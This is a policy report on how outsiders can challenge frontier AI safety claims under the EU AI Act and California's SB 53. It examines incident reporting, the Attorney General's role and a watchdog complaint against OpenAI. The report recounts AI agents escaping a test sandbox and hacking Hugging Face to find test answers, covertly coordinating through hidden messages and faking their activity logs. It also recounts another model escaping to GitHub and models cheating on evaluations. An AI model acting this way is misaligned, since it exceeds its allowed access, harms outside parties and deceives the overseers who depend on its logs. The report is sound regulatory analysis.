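# Legal routes for challenging frontier AI safety claims in the EU and California

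## Frontier safety claims, the two laws and what a challenge needs

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety claims, which are statements that a model's severe risks are acceptable or that a stated safeguard is in place and works. The large developers began making these claims voluntarily. Two laws now require them to describe in writing how they handle severe risks: the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Both laws also give people outside the companies some way to tell a public authority that a claim looks wrong.

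### A claim about cyberattacks

In July 2026 OpenAI released a system card, the safety testing report that accompanies a new model, for its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three reaches "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's risk rules. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

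The claim rests largely on an internal test called VulnLMP. OpenAI had Sol look for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, with tools that let it pursue many leads in parallel over several days. Sol found credible flaws and turned some into building blocks for an attack, in one case getting further than its predecessor had with the same flaw. It did not assemble a complete working exploit, which OpenAI attributed mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work. OpenAI inferred that the result also applies to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and do worse on related tests.

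An outsider who doubted the claim would have trouble testing it. The public can use GPT-5.6 only behind safeguards that block suspected hacking, so a failed attack might show that the safeguards work but reveal little about the model's underlying ability. Security professionals can apply to OpenAI for versions with fewer safeguards. VulnLMP is internal to OpenAI, and the card's description of it gives neither the number of runs nor a full list of the software that Sol attacked. OpenAI named two of the targets, Chromium and Firefox, in a separate announcement, where it also conceded that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

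Records of what happens outside the tests are also hard to obtain. On 21 July, twelve days after the card's publication, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). A reader could reasonably question whether the card's claim still held. That depends on which models took part, how well defended the target was and how much direction the models had, and the two companies held the detailed records.

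Safety claims also become outdated quickly. On 3 September, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, does meet the Critical threshold. This does not make the July claim false, because Astra is a different model. But a year-long challenge could easily end after the model in dispute had been superseded.

OpenAI's card is more detailed than many such documents need to be, and the difficulty goes well beyond one company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent scrutiny of AI developers, finds that AI gets less rigorous outside checking in several respects than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. The paper argues that publishing more would not be enough to fix this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

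Some outsiders do get access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested early versions of Sol with the biological content filters switched off, and OpenAI summarised its findings in the card. But such access is usually by invitation. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, writes that developers "may engage" outside assessors, at times and depths suited to the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo has an obvious interest in deeper access, but the EU's regulator has since met a similar problem. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after incidents that summer to be insufficient, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests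 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

### The AI Act and SB 53

The part of the AI Act that matters for frontier safety claims covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This class includes models with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps (European Commission, *Article 51*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class by decision, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel that advises it.

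High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on the models. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale.

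The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as the European Commission announced in *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Its AI Office, which supervises these providers, has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. These powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, including the United States, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

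California's law is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and only they face the statute's civil penalties.

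SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with figures. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
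- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risk from lawful federal government activity.

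These differences affect what an outsider can usefully dispute. Someone who thinks a developer has understated the danger of mass disinformation has an argument under the AI Act but would struggle to fit it into California's definition. A claim about autonomous hacking can matter under both laws, but in California only if the foreseeable damage is large enough. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but outside SB 53.

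Outsiders may not know whether a company is covered, since the developer is the one who knows its training compute and a private company does not have to publish its revenue. The California Legislature seems to have seen this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

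California's Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of critical safety incidents, the four kinds of event that frontier developers must report. The Attorney General, the state's chief law officer, enforces the statute in court. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an approach in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management while public bodies gain the power to check what the companies say about it. This is a fair description of the design, but how much checking takes place depends a good deal on what information reaches those bodies and who sends it.

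### Who the outsiders are

Members of the public and campaign groups start with the least evidence. They have published documents, news reports and the same access to the model as ordinary users. They can also put pressure on regulators. Soares reports that shortly before EU enforcement began, researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI, one of the organisers, wanted that message on record before the first decisions.

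Independent researchers and professional evaluators can run their own tests, and their findings are harder to dismiss. But the best access to a model often comes from the developer whose claim they would be disputing.

The AI Act calls a company that integrates a model into an AI system a "downstream provider". A downstream provider that uses another company's model sees how it behaves with real customers, and may hold technical documentation that the public never sees. But it also depends on its supplier, which gives it a reason to hesitate before complaining.

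The EU's scientific panel consists of 60 experts who are independent of the AI companies and support the AI Office and national authorities. Their alerts have a legal status that a letter from a university laboratory lacks. SB 53 creates no equivalent body.

Employees may be the only people able to disclose a company's internal evidence. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the EU, people who work with a provider can use a secure reporting tool that the AI Office runs, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has separate channels for complaints from the public and reports from downstream providers.

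Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The campaign group somewhat overstates the point, because frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and large ones must also send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these are the developers' own accounts, and an official who wants another account will usually need to get it from someone else.

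Neither law lets a researcher, customer or citizen challenge a developer's safety claim before a tribunal, question the company about it and get a ruling on whether it is true. Each law lets outsiders inform an authority, which may then act. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. A covered employee can sue over retaliation, but that case would be about how the company treated the employee, and the model's safety would be at most a secondary issue. SB 53 also leaves existing legal rights unchanged, so someone injured by a model may still have an ordinary claim for the injury.

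### Five questions to ask of any route

Routes with similar-sounding names, such as an incident report and a complaint, can lead to quite different outcomes. Five questions help to tell the routes apart.

1. Where is the claim written down? A food inspector can test a jar labelled "nut-free" because the promise is on the label, while a shopkeeper's spoken assurance is harder to pin down. OpenAI's cyber claim is public. Other claims sit in a Model Report, the document in which signatories of the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice justify a model's release to the AI Office, or in the frontier AI framework that a large developer must publish under SB 53.

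2. Who may object? In England anyone can comment on a neighbour's plan to build, but only the applicant can appeal if the council refuses it. Safety claims raise the same issue, since a route may be open to everyone, or only to people with a particular job or official role.

3. What evidence can they reach? A diner who falls ill can describe the meal, but it takes an inspector to enter the kitchen. For AI the kitchen holds the unrestricted model, the full test results and the incident logs, and an outsider's first task may be to give an authority enough reason to look inside.

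4. Who decides, and must they answer? A customer who takes a dispute with a bank to an ombudsman can expect a decision with reasons. Someone who rings a tax-fraud hotline may never learn what came of the call. SB 53 contains a small example of the difference: Cal OES must review incident reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public.

5. What can follow? Drivers' complaints about faulty brakes may lead to nothing, to a fine or to the recall of every car of that type. For general-purpose models, fines under the AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit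 Modell-Rückruf* (2026). SB 53 provides for no recall. Its civil penalty stops at $1 million per violation, which for a company just above the $500 million line is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

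## Incident reports to California's emergency services office

An incident can test a safety claim harder than most outsiders could, because it shows what a model and its safeguards did when something went wrong. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report the most serious incidents to Cal OES, and it lets the public report them too. But the developers' duty is narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Cal OES took the view that the law did not require a report.

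### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Death or bodily injury that results when someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds to an input.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.
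3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception by a frontier model against its developer, which undermines the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

The categories for stolen weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control all require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES until the theft had led to injury or death. A model could also escape its developer's control and run on outside servers for months without triggering the loss-of-control category, if it hurt nobody.

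Financial damage enters the definition only through catastrophic risk, where the threshold is more than $1 billion from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost its victims $200 million and injured nobody would be well below that threshold.

Deception is therefore the only category that can cover a near miss. It is also the hardest to apply, because it depends on how the model behaved towards its developer, what the developer designed its evaluation to do and how much the event shows about future risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their own frontier AI laws.

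### What developers must send

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This authority could be the police or a public safety agency, so the most urgent warnings may go to another agency before Cal OES.

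SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the reporting period could start when a company notices strange behaviour in its logs or when it understands what happened, which may be weeks later.

The report could be only a few sentences long. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

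*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary published by the legal research institute LawAI, lists the details a government would need to judge an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 53 requires none of them. The list covers how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, and how the models' safeguards differed from those on public versions. It also covers how quickly the developer detected and contained the attack, when it alerted the victims, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

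Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report.

Cal OES may also let developers report under federal rules instead, if it finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards. Those rules need not provide for any report to California, so the state could receive fewer reports even if developers complied fully.

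Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. They could be valuable because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can try them.

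Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report whatever assessments it happens to make, and no minimum standards apply, it has a reason to assess less often or less rigorously. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess risk from internal use. They can face a penalty if they do not follow it. But each developer writes its own framework and could promise little in it.

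Cal OES must keep the summaries confidential and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute expressly allows it to share incident reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but this permission does not cover the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because information about unreleased models may be especially relevant to national security, and a state emergency office has limited means to act on it.

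### How a member of the public files

Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal as developers, and they give the same four pieces of information. Cal OES links to the portal from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which describes submissions as confidential. SB 53 does not limit reporting to Californians or to people harmed by the incident.

The hard part of filing a report is likely to be explaining why the incident qualifies. A user who gets an alarming answer from a chatbot has little evidence about what happened to the developer's controls. The victim of an attack will know more, but may not know who was behind it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If Hugging Face had filed a report during that time, it could have described the attack in detail but would have struggled to show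 that a frontier model was responsible, or whose model it was.

Cal OES does not have to read reports from the public. If it does read one, SB 53 does not require it to acknowledge the report, investigate, give reasons or tell the sender what happened. The statute also gives Cal OES no power to demand documents from a developer or test a model. Cal OES could ask the developer for an explanation, but the developer could decline. It could also forward the report, which may be more useful if the report reaches the Attorney General, who can take a large developer to court. Before forwarding a report, Cal OES must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

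Incident reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public-records law, so someone who files a report cannot use that law to find out what the developer said about the same event. The Legislature said that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". The exemption does not stop people from publishing their own accounts, and a researcher with good evidence may well get more attention that way.

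The public will get some information from an annual report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor, beginning on 1 January 2027. The report must give anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed. It need not count reports from the public that Cal OES decides not to review. Because there are few frontier developers, Cal OES may have to remove a lot of detail to keep them anonymous, including detail that would help an outsider check a particular safety claim.

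### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability internally. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the models off the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack an outside company.

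Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

OpenAI then gave limited access to outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another AI research group. According to an account of their late August report in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, agents had left secret messages for one another on a message board inside OpenAI's systems. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

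The inquiry behind these findings was narrow. It covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. It ended three days before Hugging Face's announcement, so it left out the days in which OpenAI's role became public. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective its relevant safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

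Those exclusions remove much of what matters to anyone disputing OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thought the researchers had done a good job within their remit but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when. The investigators could hardly have insisted on a wider remit, because OpenAI had no obligation to admit them.

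### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The categories that require harm are fairly easy to rule out because, as Arnold and Llerena note, the intrusion caused no physical injury and only limited monetary harm. That leaves the deception category, and they find some uncertainty in every part of it.

The first condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to undermine its controls or monitoring. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may just have been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

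The METR and Redwood findings make the case for deception much stronger. OpenAI relies on activity logs to see what its agents are doing, so faked entries look like concealment from OpenAI. SB 53 does not define deception, so a lawyer for the company could still argue that it implies an intention to mislead, which is difficult to establish for an AI agent.

The next condition is that the deception took place outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED seems to have read this exclusion too broadly when it wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met because, as far as they knew, the test set specific hacking tasks in a controlled environment and nobody had planned for an attack on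 a real company. OpenAI could reply that rewarding models for defeating security controls also encourages them to defeat the test's own controls. This reply is weaker if the models also faked their logs, since nothing in the public description of the test suggests that it called for faking them.

The last condition, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is probably the hardest to satisfy. The intrusion resembled an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, two kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or of property damage above $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion was far from causing harm on that scale. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential consequences of its actions to some extent. If any increase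 were enough, this condition would exclude very little.

One can reasonably argue the opposite, because hundreds of agents cooperated to attack an outside company without being instructed to. This behaviour may be better evidence of future risk than the modest damage. An event can demonstrate increased risk without causing the harm itself, and the deception category would add little to the others if it required such harm. However, SB 53 does not explain how large an increase must be to count as "material", or what to compare it with. The developer makes this judgement first, when it decides whether to file.

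Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is that SB 53 requires a report only if a model has both deceived its developer and become more dangerous, when governments need incident reports to find out whether either is true. For example, if OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident by 21 July, its report was due by 5 August, weeks before the outside investigators published their evidence about the logs.

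On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told lawmakers at a hearing of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. As Mission Local reported the remark, he did not identify which condition was missing. A spokesperson later defended the agency's position to Mission Local, arguing that SB 53 is not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

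That defence is true, but it does not answer the main concern. The state could learn a great deal about frontier models from the Hugging Face intrusion, but nothing about them from a cybersecurity incident such as the theft of an AI company's payroll data. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible on the wording, mainly because of the condition about catastrophic risk, but the wording is too uncertain to justify much confidence in it. The faked logs have since made the conclusion look somewhat weaker. Nothing in SB 53 makes Cal OES's view binding on the Attorney General, who enforces the duty to report and has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

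Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, complained at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. California learned about most of them because the companies chose to disclose them. The EU has a separate duty to report serious incidents, and its AI Office sent OpenAI a formal request for information.

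### How the definition became so narrow

The definition was a political compromise. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Wiener wrote SB 53 as a lighter alternative based on transparency, and the Legislature narrowed it further before passing it.

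The California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, lists the late changes. The amendments limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed companies' assessments of risk from internal use from the public disclosure rules. Companies now send confidential summaries to Cal OES instead.

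The California Assembly (2025), in its privacy committee's analysis, wrote that the bill's authors had revised it "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The analysis of the September amendments does not identify which incident categories changed, but the effect of requiring injury is clear enough from the final text. Without that requirement, a loss-of-control category would very probably have covered the agents' escape in July, regardless of any conclusion about deception.

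The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still opposed the bill after these changes. They argued that the 15-day deadline was too inflexible, because a company might not know all the facts by then, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also considered quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary, and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them from Cal OES. Anthropic supported the bill, which it thought would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

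The July case partly supports the trade groups' concern about timing, since important facts took more than 15 days to become public. But SB 53 requires so little detail in a report that a company could file one during an investigation and amend it later, which weakens the concern.

### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It described such incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's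 development.

This wording would fit the Hugging Face intrusion well but would exclude other worrying events. On 20 July OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That escape would count only if the model broke through GitHub's security or exposed someone's confidential information. An incident in which a model deceived its developer's monitoring system while remaining inside the company would not count unless it met the existing deception category.

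OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring is more useful than its definition. The duty to report starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that watches its models less closely will have fewer incidents to report. A broader definition would do little to change that, and could even encourage companies to monitor less. A duty to monitor would reduce the benefit of not knowing about incidents.

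There are reasons to be sceptical of the request. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI reported that stronger security for training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research.

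Kimura's objection applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. Closely supervising every training run and evaluation takes staff and computing power, an expense a small developer would notice. Writing a short report on an incident the company has already discovered costs very little. SB 53's computing threshold also excludes most start-ups.

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader change that would cover model theft and loss of control even where nobody comes to harm. They would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They would keep today's narrower categories for longer, more burdensome disclosures. A public agency could adjust the rules, and could investigate when a report left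 important questions unanswered.

The main difficulty with this approach is that it might produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt had to be reported, Cal OES would have trouble finding the important reports. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated that even the current duties might cost the office a few million dollars a year, depending mostly on staffing. California could limit the volume by requiring individual reports only when a model's actions affected systems outside its test environment, and periodic summaries of the rest. This rule would have covered both the Hugging Face intrusion and the GitHub escape without requiring anyone to prove deception.

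Broader reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems, especially if reports led to bad publicity or penalties. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum standards for risk assessment so that companies gain less by neglecting it. Where writing a long report would distract from containing an incident, they propose a brief initial notice, followed by a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem. These measures are sensible, but an outsider would learn less from an anonymised report about whether a particular company's claim was true.

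The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on possible changes to the law. One was to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently reported. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting report, which recommended expanding incident reporting. Bauer-Kahan's committee had already held another hearing on SB 53 in late October, where lawmakers promised a "comprehensive" set of bills for the next session, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

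Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill as extending the reporting duty to the loss-of-control incidents of the previous summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about it. The office lacked this power in August, when it had to rely largely on what OpenAI chose to reveal.

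In *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of AB 1, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports the bill on the expectation that its authors will fix some technical problems. He notes that it would also lower the size threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure. This would cover more developers and make cost a more serious concern. The 24-hour deadline also seems hard to reconcile with Arnold and Llerena's advice that events like the Hugging Face intrusion may allow slower reporting. The deadline would be easier to justify if the first report could stay as short as it is under SB 53.

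By early December 2026, California had not changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI had made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the AI safety laws that Newsom signed in September dealt with independent verification bodies and auditors. AB 1 was still a bill. There was also no official count of incident reports to Cal OES from developers or the public. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports, showed the first annual report due on 1 January 2027 and no filing yet. If developers have read the law as Cal OES did in August, that report may describe very few incidents.

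## California's ban on misleading safety statements and the Attorney General's role

Unlike Cal OES, Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue a large frontier developer if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its published safety promises. An outside researcher who cannot show that a model is dangerous might still be able to show that the company released it without a safeguard it had promised.

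### What developers have to publish

The most important document is the frontier AI framework, which every large frontier developer must publish on its website. SB 53 lists ten subjects it must cover, including how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

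SB 53 prescribes the subjects a developer's framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. For example, a company has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but could write that it uses outside assessors whenever it thinks they would help. The framework has legal force because the developer must also follow it. A company can face a penalty for releasing a model without an outside test only if it promised one. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although a thin framework may embarrass a company whose competitors have published detailed ones.

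Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They may change them, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it, and provide a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report. OpenAI's July claim that GPT-5.6 stays below the company's Critical level for hacking is the kind of result the report should include.

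A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. This matters for the Hugging Face intrusion because one of the models involved was unreleased. The company's framework must cover internal use, but outsiders have no published test results for such a model to compare with the framework.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it, but SB 53 gives outsiders no procedure for contesting a redaction. The law's use of the word "summaries" may be a bigger obstacle than redaction, because a developer can leave a great deal out of a summary without redacting anything.

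### Which statements the ban covers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban does not mention any particular kind of document, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews as well as system cards.

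The ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith, provided they were also reasonable in the circumstances. If an executive said a test environment was secure and sincerely believed it, but had ignored repeated warnings about it, the statement might meet only the first condition.

The exception makes timing important. If someone disputed OpenAI's July claim about GPT-5.6 by pointing to the Hugging Face intrusion, the legal question would be what OpenAI knew, or should have known, on the day it published the card. A later attack could suggest that the claim was wrong, but the evidence of what OpenAI knew is in test logs and internal messages, which an outsider cannot see.

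A developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation. The good-faith exception does not cover that violation, so a developer that honestly misread its framework could still owe a penalty.

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before the amendments of September 2025. The law does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a misleading sentence that appears on twenty web pages counts as one violation or twenty. It provides only for a financial penalty in these cases, and does not expressly let a court order a developer to correct a statement, add a safeguard or stop a test.

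Anyone can send the Attorney General evidence of a violation, but he does not have to reply, investigate or give reasons. If he investigates, he can issue subpoenas, which give him much better access than any outsider has. His office will need people who can interpret what it obtains. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

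### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

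These safeguards deal with misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. According to Nolan, the framework calls for them when a model has high cybersecurity risk, to prevent it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the missing safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model.

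Nathan Calvin of Encode AI disagreed that the criteria were ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of calling them unclear instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

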